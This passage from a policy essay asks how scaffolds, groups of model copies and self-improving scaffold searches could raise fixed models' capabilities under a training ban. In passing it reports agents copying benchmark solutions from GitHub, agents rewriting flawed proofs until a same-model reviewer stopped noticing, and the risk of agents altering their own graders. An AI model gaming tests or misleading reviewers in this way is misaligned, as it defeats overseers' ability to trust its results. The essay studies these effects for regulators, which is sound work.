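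Scaffolds also differ in how many tokens they use. On Terminal-Bench, Guo and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.9% in the Terminus 2 scaffold and 76.4% in Meta-Harness. The median run used 79,000 input tokens in Terminus 2 and 755,000 in Meta-Harness. Some of the 13.5-point difference may come from processing nearly ten times as many tokens. But more tokens did not help Kimi K3 much, and Starace's better scaffolds used fewer, so computation can't fully explain the differences between scaffolds.

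Faults in a benchmark can hide a scaffold's gain or create a false one. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they checked for behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. Agents also cheated. One frontier model copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after Dan and colleagues blocked the site. A scaffold with good web search can raise a score this way without making the agent any better at programming. The cleaned-up benchmark has a different limitation, which is that strong models now solve almost all of its tasks. When a model already solves 97% of them, a scaffold can add at most three percentage points.

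How much a scaffold adds also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest controlled comparisons. It tested ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on three benchmarks, using two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent usually changes a few functions in an existing project, OpenCode's advantage was small for the best models. On ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines. OpenCode added 8.8 points on this benchmark for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model in each family.

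Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out where such gains come from. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised the Qwen model's score by 4.6 points and the DeepSeek model's by 3.5. Helpers with specialised instructions added slightly more. Shortening the record of the run lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, apparently because the agent lost requirements it still needed. All the parts together raised the scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points and the number of prompt tokens by only 16% and 7%.

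Their records of individual runs suggest that the scaffold helped mainly by improving how the agent explored. In one task, the agent in the minimal scaffold tried the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With the fuller scaffold, it made 43 trials and passed 68%. In another task, the agent in the minimal scaffold made only three trials before it started writing. The fuller scaffold led it to make 45, and its result rose from 62% to 75%. These two cases were hand-picked, but they show how a scaffold can improve the result without a larger budget.

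### Do better models need scaffolds less?

There is an intuitive argument that they do. A strong model can plan, keep track of its work and notice its own mistakes, so software that does these things for it should become redundant. Starace registered this prediction before collecting any data, and the results on the harder questions went against it. Other comparisons point both ways:

| Tasks and measure | Gain for a weaker model (points) | Gain for a stronger model (points) | Source |
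|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13.6 | Claude Sonnet 4: 5.5 | Hu and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3-Max: 6.0 | Qwen3.7-Max: 2.7 | Hu and colleagues |
| GAIA, easier questions, best over worst scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5: 25 | Claude Opus 4.7: 3 | Starace |
| GAIA, harder questions, best over worst scaffold | Claude Haiku 4.5: 26 | Claude Opus 4.7: 28 | Starace |

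The GAIA figures leave out crashed runs. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap on the harder questions is 20 points for Haiku and 14 for Opus, so the evidence that the strongest model gained most is weaker than it looks in the table.

The evidence for a decline on SWE-Bench Pro is also weaker than it looks. Hu and colleagues used 300 tasks, so when the gain fell from 6 points to 2.7, the number of extra tasks solved fell from 18 to 8. They drew those tasks from the original version of the benchmark, in which Dan and colleagues later found many faults. The gain did not decline steadily across the DeepSeek models. OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and helped the newest solve only two extra tasks.

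Percentage points also exaggerate the decline, because a better model has fewer failures left to remove. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mini-SWE-agent failed on 47.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and OpenHands failed on 29% fewer tasks than that. With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands had 16% fewer failures than mini-SWE-agent, so its advantage did shrink, but by less than the points suggest. Another scaffold, which Hu and colleagues list as "Tools", reduced failures by 22% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 17% with Claude Opus 4, while its gain in points fell by almost half across the three models.

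Hu and colleagues suggest a threshold that would fit most of these results. A complex scaffold adds most when the model is strong enough to use it but doesn't already find the task easy. As models improve, they stop needing scaffolds for easier tasks and become able to use them on harder ones. This would explain why gains shrink on familiar repair work, which developers have probably also trained their models to do, and why the strongest models gain most on ProgramBench. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 fits as well, since Astra was far from solving everything on the Standard harness. Mingbird's large gains for a tiny model fit less well, but Wang and Huang had designed it around the mistakes that tiny models make, which may explain them.

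So the claim holds for a fixed set of tasks that models are coming to master, but the evidence is against it as a general rule. A government that froze training would also want to know how much an old model can improve as people write better scaffolds for it. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard allows a rough estimate. GPT-5 scored between 33.9% and 49.6%, depending on the scaffold. In Terminus 2, a basic scaffold, GPT-5 scored 35.2% and the later GPT-5.2 scored 54.0%, so the best scaffold listed for GPT-5 closed most of the gap between them. GPT-5.5 reached 82.2% in the same scaffold that had taken GPT-5 to 49.6%. On this evidence, a scaffold was worth somewhat less than one step between versions. That may understate what scaffolds could add under a training ban, which would give people a strong reason to keep improving them for old models, whereas few would have kept writing them for GPT-5 once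 better models were available.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use a family of models whose training computation is public, so that the results could be expressed as a CEG. Five models of increasing size would be enough. Each would run in at least four scaffolds, from a minimal loop to the best available, with the same underlying tools and at several fixed token budgets. The tasks would have to be new and range from easy to very hard, so that no model solved nearly all or nearly none of them. The agents would have no access to published solutions, and the researchers would grade the results on a separate machine, as Dan and colleagues did.

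Tuning effort is harder to equalise across models than computation. Starace reports that METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study and less on the others. A model whose scaffold gets less tuning will seem to gain less from scaffolding. The fairest approach would be to give each model its own team with the same number of hours, or to tune every scaffold with the same automated search.

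With five models, four scaffolds, three budgets, 300 tasks and five attempts at each, the experiment would take 90,000 runs. At a million tokens per run, that is 90 billion tokens, roughly three times what Hu and colleagues used. A large laboratory or a government institute could afford it. If the CEG fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest on tasks of every difficulty, the claim that better models need scaffolds less would be right. If the CEG stayed level or rose on the hard tasks, regulators relying on a training limit would underestimate what the largest permitted models can do by at least as much as they would for small ones.

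Policymakers would also need a slower experiment. Somebody would have to keep one capable model unchanged, put it in the best new scaffolds every six months and test it on the same private tasks. It would take two or three years of results to show whether the gains from new scaffolds level off or continue.

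## Many copies of one model working together

Anyone who can run one copy of a model can usually run a hundred, so a rule that permits a model because a single copy is harmless has to account for what many copies can do together. The copies can all attempt the same problem, which requires a good checker to identify a successful answer. They can vote on an answer, which works only if the right answer is the most common one. Or an orchestrator can divide a larger job among them, if the job has separable parts.

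### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. For a success rate of s and n attempts, the chance is

1 − (1 − s)^n

Real models can gain a great deal this way. The early study *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers to each mathematics problem, and Bay and Yearick reanalysed its records in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). On a set of competition problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of its attempts, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was right on 98% of the problems.

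The formula applies to a single problem and overestimates success on a set of problems that vary in difficulty. If a model averages 2% because it solves half the problems 4% of the time and never solves the other half, 100 attempts at each problem will produce at least one right answer on about 49% of the problems, while the formula gives 87%. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem, but the chance of success differed between problems and was very low for some.

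Someone still has to pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts at the problem the model solves 2% of the time, the checker would accept about 20 right answers and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. The first accepted answer would then be right only about 29% of the time. More attempts don't improve these odds, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. For the first accepted answer to be right 90% of the time, the checker could accept only about 0.2% of wrong answers.

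Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They ran a larger set of hidden tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones, and many of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also assigned a penalty to each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the compute used. Problems that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the ordinary tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

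Those models were from 2024, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Repeated attempts help most where checking is nearly perfect. Software can verify a formal proof, and a person trying to break into a computer can see whether they got in, but a new theory of a disease has no such quick test.

### Voting and debate

A group without a checker can take a vote, which works well if the wrong answers vary. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. With enough votes the right answer wins, even though most votes are wrong. But if the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer wins instead, and adding votes makes this more likely.

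Bay and Yearick measured both effects in a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and voting raised this to 45%. Adding more than about 64 attempts did not improve the vote, although at least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. On almost half of the problems, the model had produced the right answer but the vote had selected a wrong one.

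Voting can do more harm than good on harder questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and found that voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Agreement among the answers was a poor guide to whether they were right, so even a unanimous vote can't be assumed to be correct.

Mixing different models helps less than one might expect, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model is a demanding standard, since users may not know in advance which model that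 is.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n opinions with correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three forecasters are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 at 0.2. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they share any error that one of them makes consistently.

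Copies could instead discuss their answers and correct each other. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five agents answered a question and then debated it. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple vote on the five answers given before the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also sample several answers.

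A simple model in the same paper shows how discussion can lower accuracy. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The group then drifts towards 67% accuracy wherever it starts. A group that starts at 50% improves, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round and keeps falling.

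### Dividing the work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the controlled comparisons discussed here. It covers nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group: one with an orchestrator, one in which the agents debated as equals, a hybrid of the two, and one in which the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Prompts, tools and reasoning budgets were the same throughout.

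| Tasks | One agent (%) | Best group (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8 | 34.7 | about 21 |
| Terminal-Bench (typing commands to a computer) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Finance Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9 | 63.1 | about 55 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2 | 51.1 | 44.4 |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
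| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 | about 56 |

On the finance tasks, the group with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. One worker could examine the news and regulatory announcements, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, while a single agent went through the same material in sequence and ran out of room to examine it in depth. The planning tasks did not divide into separate parts like this, and all four kinds of group did 39% to 70% worse on them than a single agent. In Minecraft, for example, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A group assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and then spent much of its budget on messages.

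On average, groups scored 0.3% lower than single agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once one agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The table roughly fits this, except for the office tasks. But the study covers only six sets of tasks, and the statistical term for this ceiling is no longer significant in the strictest analysis, so 45% is a rule of thumb at best.

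Groups of agents made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent when an orchestrator or the other agents reviewed the results. They made slightly more errors than a single agent when they worked separately without comparing outputs.

Groups with an orchestrator also used about three times as many tokens per success as a single agent, and hybrid groups used five times as many. This is hard to reconcile with equal budgets unless Kim and colleagues matched only the agents' reasoning and not the messages between them. If so, the table makes the groups look better than it would if total budgets were equal.

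Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect groups of agents to do worse than a single agent. A worker's report can't contain more information about the answer than the full record it was written from. A single agent that has the whole record and uses it perfectly should therefore do at least as well as a group that passes summaries around. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five group designs on questions that require chaining several facts. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, the single agent was best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any useful reasoning.

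Groups can gain in two ways that the argument doesn't cover. First, models don't use long records perfectly, and Tran and Kiela found that groups become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of its record. Second, workers can gather more material than one agent has room to read, but they then have to share what they find and use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each member of a debating group a different part of the evidence, the group did worse than random guessing among the four options.

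Developers' own reports are more favourable. Anthropic found that a research system with Claude Opus 4 directing several Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. When asked to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the group divided up the companies and completed the task, while the single agent searched them one by one and failed. Anthropic attributes most of the advantage to computation. On a test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. According to Anthropic figures reported by Constellation Research, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. A group therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the 90.2% result does not show how well one agent would have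 done with that many.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

The best evidence that a group can solve problems its base model can't solve alone comes from research mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a project coordinator divides a question among several lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call on agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Reviewers look for errors before a result goes into the system's report. The system uses commercially available Gemini models without special training.

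Epoch AI tested the system on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that mathematicians wrote as short research projects. Epoch entered the problems itself, and Google's developers did not see them. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, the highest score of any AI system as of May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that most of the system runs on, had scored 19%. Three of the 23 were problems that no tested system had solved before.

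Not all 29 points can be credited to teamwork. Epoch had used its own scaffold to test the base model, with a Python interpreter and a hard limit on tokens, while the co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. Some of the co-mathematician's agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system, so it did not consist purely of copies of one model. On a separate internal test, some of its successes came from tools that a single agent could also have used. It solved a tiling problem by turning it into a logic puzzle for a standard program, and an algebra problem by finding the exact wording of published theorems.

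Other successes on the internal test do look like division of labour. On a combinatorics problem, the reviewers found errors in the theoretical part similar to those the base model had made on its own. The system eventually corrected them while other agents wrote the code.

Review also failed in two ways. Sometimes an agent that could not repair a flawed argument kept rewriting it until the reviewer no longer noticed the flaw, so the group agreed on a wrong proof. At other times the author and reviewer never agreed, and the revisions had less and less to do with the mathematics. Zheng and colleagues say the false agreement was relatively rare, but it is the failure one would expect when author and reviewer run on the same or closely related models, and it also makes the result hard for people to check.

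### The port of Bun

Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He published the main account of the work, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), on 8 July. In it he discloses that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and that he works at Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

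According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner split the rewrite into four workflows, each with its own working copy of the code and 16 Claude agents. These 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days, and agents looking for faults reviewed each change twice. Sumner had barred slow commands, including Rust's build tool, so nothing compiled at first. Claude then spent about twelve hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors.

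Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the installed Claude Code program for traces of Rust source files and found 563 file names, many of them from Bun. He concluded that the new version was already running on millions of devices.

At the same pace, one agent would have needed about four months for the translation, so the group saved a lot of time. But the group may not have done anything a single agent couldn't have done eventually. Porting is unusually well suited to parallel work, because the old program shows how the new one should behave in most cases and the compiler catches many mistakes. Sumner also designed the workflow and changed it when it ran too slowly, so a skilled person did some of the coordination.

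### Collective intelligence or coordination costs

Optimists compare many copies of a model to a human organisation. A company of engineers of ordinary ability can build an airliner, which no engineer could build alone. Copies have some advantages over employees, since they are quick to add and all have the same training. Each copy also has its own working record, so together they can handle far more material than one agent can read. On this view, small experiments are a poor test of what many copies can do. Kim and colleagues mostly tested groups of three or four agents on tasks that took a single agent about seven turns, and nobody would expect a company to outperform one employee on such a short job.

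On the sceptical view, coordination uses up the gain from adding agents. In the data of Kim and colleagues, the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. Their formula, extended to ten agents, gives about 157 turns for a job that takes one agent seven. They tested up to nine agents with two Gemini models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one peaked with fewer when its agents debated as equals. A good hierarchy might reduce the coordination needed, as it does in companies, because most agents would need to talk only to their own coordinator.

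I think shared blind spots are the harder limit to overcome. People in a company have different training, so an inspector may notice what a designer overlooked. Different prompts can direct copies of a model to different parts of a problem, but they can't supply an understanding that the weights lack. An external check can make up for some of this, as the compiler did in the Bun project and the logic program did in Google's tiling problem.

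The evidence so far therefore supports the sceptics on reasoning problems that fit in one agent's record and on tasks whose steps depend on each other. It favours groups on jobs with many parts that can be done separately, especially if something other than the model can tell good work from bad. On those jobs, many copies of a permitted model could achieve much more than a test of a single copy would suggest. They would usually use more computation, however, so a limit on total computation might catch this.

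Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether groups of hundreds of agents can develop abilities that their members lack. There is little research on this, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that few studies of software development examine group size, coordination overhead and performance together.

A good test would follow Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proposed rule, which credits a group with a gain only if the method it is compared with had at least as many resources. If five agents debate for two rounds and their answers are about as long as the question, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers, so it should be compared with a vote among 20 answers, not five. For long projects, researchers could give the same total number of tokens, including those used for messages, to one agent working in sequence, to many agents working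 separately with a checker, and to organised groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. All would need the same model, tools and checker, and the tasks should take days and vary in how easily they can be divided.

If the organised groups solved problems that the others could not, and their lead grew with size, that would be strong evidence for collective intelligence. If the lead levelled off at a few agents, or disappeared when a single agent had enough time, groups would mostly be a way of using computation faster. Google could run a small version of this test now by giving a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent the co-mathematician's tools and token budget on the same kind of problems.

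## AI systems that write and improve scaffolds

People designed nearly all the scaffolds described so far. But a scaffold is ordinary software, so a model that can write software can also write scaffolds, including the one it runs in. An engineer who tunes a scaffold by hand usually tries a few designs. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a model write and test about sixty in a few hours.

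For a training ban, it matters whether such searches run out of improvements or whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

### The search loop

Take a coding agent whose editing tool can only replace whole files.

1. The agent attempts a set of test tasks. The search program stores its code, its scores and its trajectories, which are the full records of its runs.
2. A model called the proposer reads these records. It sees that the agent often damages long files when it rewrites them, so it writes a new editing tool that can replace a few lines at a time.
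3. The search program runs the changed agent on test tasks and scores it.
4. The score decides whether the new version enters an archive. Some searches also keep weaker versions, because a later change may build on them.
5. The proposer picks up a version from the archive and the next round begins.

Only the scaffold's code changes, and the model's weights stay fixed. The model that proposes the changes can be the same one that does the tasks or a stronger one.

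In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, a proposer that saw only earlier code and scores produced scaffolds with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding written summaries of the runs barely helped (34.9%), but full trajectories raised the median to 50.0%. A trajectory can show the proposer where a run went wrong, which a score alone cannot.

The loop also needs an automatic score, so it works best on tasks with a good answer checker. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement was strongest where a formal verifier checked the results and weakest where a model judged its own work. The system proposing changes must not be able to alter the checker, since rewriting a test is often easier than passing it. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage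 outside the agent's sandbox.

### What automated searches have gained

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real agent, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test score. They started with one simple agent that had a command line and a whole-file editor, and ran it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from an archive of earlier agents studied its own failures and rewrote its code. The search favoured agents with high scores and few descendants, but any agent could be chosen. Keeping lower-scoring agents available helped, because two of the changes that led to the best agent had at first lowered the score.

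The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. A separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The better agents could edit single lines, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best attempt. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred significant model fees.

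Much of the improvement carried over to other models and benchmarks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%, a bigger gain than with the older model used in the search. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

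These are large gains, but the starting agent was deliberately crude. The best evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had built for SWE-bench, counting only agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. So most of the 30 points came from catching up with what human engineers had already built.

Meta-Harness is a better test of whether a search can overtake hand-built scaffolds, because it started from good ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it raised the score of the hand-built Terminus-KIRA from 74.7% to 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the score rose from 33.7% to 37.6%. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain for Opus amounts to one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They checked the code for task-specific tricks, but this can't rule out subtler kinds of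 overfitting.

The other Meta-Harness experiments kept the final tests separate from the search. On three text-classification datasets, the scaffold it found scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much added text. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead was only 2.9 points. For olympiad mathematics, the search found a method for looking up similar solved problems that raised the average score of five models, four of which were not used in the search, from 34.1% to 38.8%. A standard keyword search did almost as well, at 37.5%.

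In both projects, people set part of the search method in advance. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) left more of it to the model. Starting with a scaffold of 49 lines of code, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks. It then read the records of its attempts and edited the scaffold while running in that same scaffold. Each new version that ran replaced the old one, whatever its score. Xu repeated the five-round process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol and tested the resulting scaffolds on tasks that the search had not used.

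The average score rose from 55.7% to 60.6%, about the same as the 59.6% that Sol scored in OpenAI's Codex. A full search cost between $203 and $650 at list prices, usually took 9 to 14 hours, and processed about 200 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion weights, processing that many tokens would take roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/250 of the level at which monitoring of a training run would begin under MIRI's draft treaty.

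On five other benchmarks, the average score rose more, from 58.5% to 70.9%, but nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark of research questions, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original scaffold often crashed on that benchmark because a search returned more text than the model could take in, and the new one cut long results short. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, which could be chance.

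Fewer crashes also explain much of the gain on the original five benchmarks. The share of runs that ended in an error fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, while the share that ended in a wrong answer rose slightly. For Sol, the search mostly prevented crashes and did little to help the model solve problems it had been getting wrong. Another model, GLM-5.3, gained 5.3 points, but more than half of that gain came from tasks it had previously answered incorrectly.

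### Strong models building for weaker ones

A strong model can also write scaffolds for a weak one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and tested the scaffolds on 3,900 questions about what the characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder received 195 of the questions with their answers and could revise its scaffold any number of times.

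With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. All 57 scaffolds improved the small model, to 76.3% on average. The best scaffold, which GPT-5.5 built, raised its score to 91.2%. When GPT-5.4-mini built scaffolds for itself, it averaged 68.1%, which was better than GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt.

On one of the four tests, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change. The builders identified this rule, and some wrote ordinary code that applied it and got every question right. About half of the scaffolds contained such code. The finished system is then partly a program written by the strong model, and the weak model does what the program can't, so this is not quite a small model becoming smarter than a large one. GPT-5.4 would presumably also have improved in a good scaffold. Qian and colleagues also built scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which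 started at 76.1%. It gained 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini with the same builders, and got slightly worse on two of the four tests.

Still, scores on these questions depended mostly on the scaffold. A scaffold people designed for this kind of reasoning brought both models to about 94%, although they had started 27 points apart.

Suppose a training ban leaves one strong model available through hosted access, while anyone can download the weights of weaker ones. Someone could use the strong model to write a scaffold for a weak one, then run the weak model with that scaffold offline indefinitely. If the government later cut off access to the strong model, users would still have the scaffolds it had written. Testing each permitted model separately would miss this gain, because the weak model's capability now depends on the best scaffold builder anyone had access to.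 It is unclear how far this extends beyond tidy test questions. It should work best where the strong model can write explicit rules for the task, and much less well where each new case needs fresh judgement.

### Where the gains shrink or disappear

The biggest reported gains come from agents that started with low scores. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists starting and final scores on SWE-bench Verified for several systems that revise part of their scaffold. One of them, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), edits its own code much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of the tasks. The last column below shows the percentage by which each system reduced its failures, calculated from the survey's scores.

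| System | Starting score (%) | Final score (%) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 17.0 | 53.0 | 43 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 20.0 | 50.0 | 38 |
| HarnessFix | 45.3 | 57.3 | 22 |
| MemCoder | 68.4 | 77.8 | 30 |
| Live-SWE-agent | 70.6 | 75.4 | 16 |
| SWE-Pruner | 70.6 | 72.0 | 5 |

The systems used different models and sometimes different subsets of the tasks, and a few changed only one component, so the table is not a controlled comparison. But it fits the idea that a search first fixes a crude agent's obvious faults and then finds less to fix.

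Some tasks are too hard for the model. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a fixed DeepSeek model rewrite its own scaffold for playing text-based games, along with its strategy for making those changes. Its progress rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four sets of moderately difficult games, but it didn't improve on an environment based on NetHack, a long and very difficult dungeon game. Zhou concludes that a scaffold can't overcome the limits of the model, and that the search for a better scaffold also needs informative scores. On NetHack the model wasn't capable enough and the scores weren't informative, so the experiment doesn't show which problem mattered more.

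A search can also make an agent worse. When Xu ran the process with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Sol, the agent's average score fell from 46.5% to 37.2%. In the first round, Luna added a feature that deleted old parts of the record when it grew too long. This sometimes deleted the user's requests, and the agent then acted aimlessly until it ran out of time. Luna interpreted this behavior as the agent repeating itself, so over the next three rounds it cut the retained record from 480,000 characters to 48,000. A check that rejected versions with lower scores would probably have stopped this.

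Stronger models make such mistakes too. Xu gave Sol two more rounds on a new kind of task, and its score on those tasks rose by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Its average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points, partly because one new rule made a category of tasks impossible.

Improvements may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Xu cites several studies in which gains shrank markedly or vanished outside the tasks used for the search. Zhou cites an evaluation that found automated searches may do no better than giving the original agent more attempts. Shah and Kathrotia of Google argue that rewriting a whole scaffold at once tends to produce this kind of overfitting. They recommend changing one component at a time and testing each change on separate tasks, and report that this did better on a SWE-bench test while using a fraction of the tokens.

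Chen and colleagues take a similar view of the wider field, judging that a large share of the gains comes from better engineering rather than from anything recursive. In one benchmark they describe, instructions written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while instructions written by models made no measurable difference. Their survey covers published papers, so it could miss better results inside AI companies. Many of the systems are also only months old, and Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only when coding agents improved in early 2026.

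### A test for compounding

A series of improvements can go on for a long time and still have a limit. Suppose the first round adds g points and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain is

g / (1 − r)

With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.5, the later rounds add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. With r = 0.9, the total approaches 100. If r is 1, every round adds 10 points and the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

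Real gains won't follow this pattern exactly, but r is a useful summary. If an evaluator had seen gains of 10 and then 5 points, and had reason to think r would stay at 0.5, they could expect further gains to total about 5 points and set a safety margin to match. No fixed margin would be enough if r stayed at 1 or above.

The published results suggest that r is below 1, but none of them measures it well. In the text-classification search by Lee and colleagues, Meta-Harness matched the next-best method's final accuracy within four attempts, and its remaining attempts together added about 11 points, so the fastest gains seem to have come early. In the first of Xu's runs with Sol, the model added 262 lines of code in the first round, then 91, 54, 32 and 20. Xu's limit on new lines shrank each round, but Sol stayed well below it. However, a short edit can be worth more than a long one, and Xu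 tested only the starting scaffold and the fifth version on held-out tasks, so the gain from each round is unknown.

The best contrary evidence comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Its gains tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. Better agents therefore seem to have been better at finding improvements, which compounding requires. But this effect could raise r from, say, 0.5 to 0.8 without taking it past 1. Zhang and colleagues report continued progress but not acceleration, and leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

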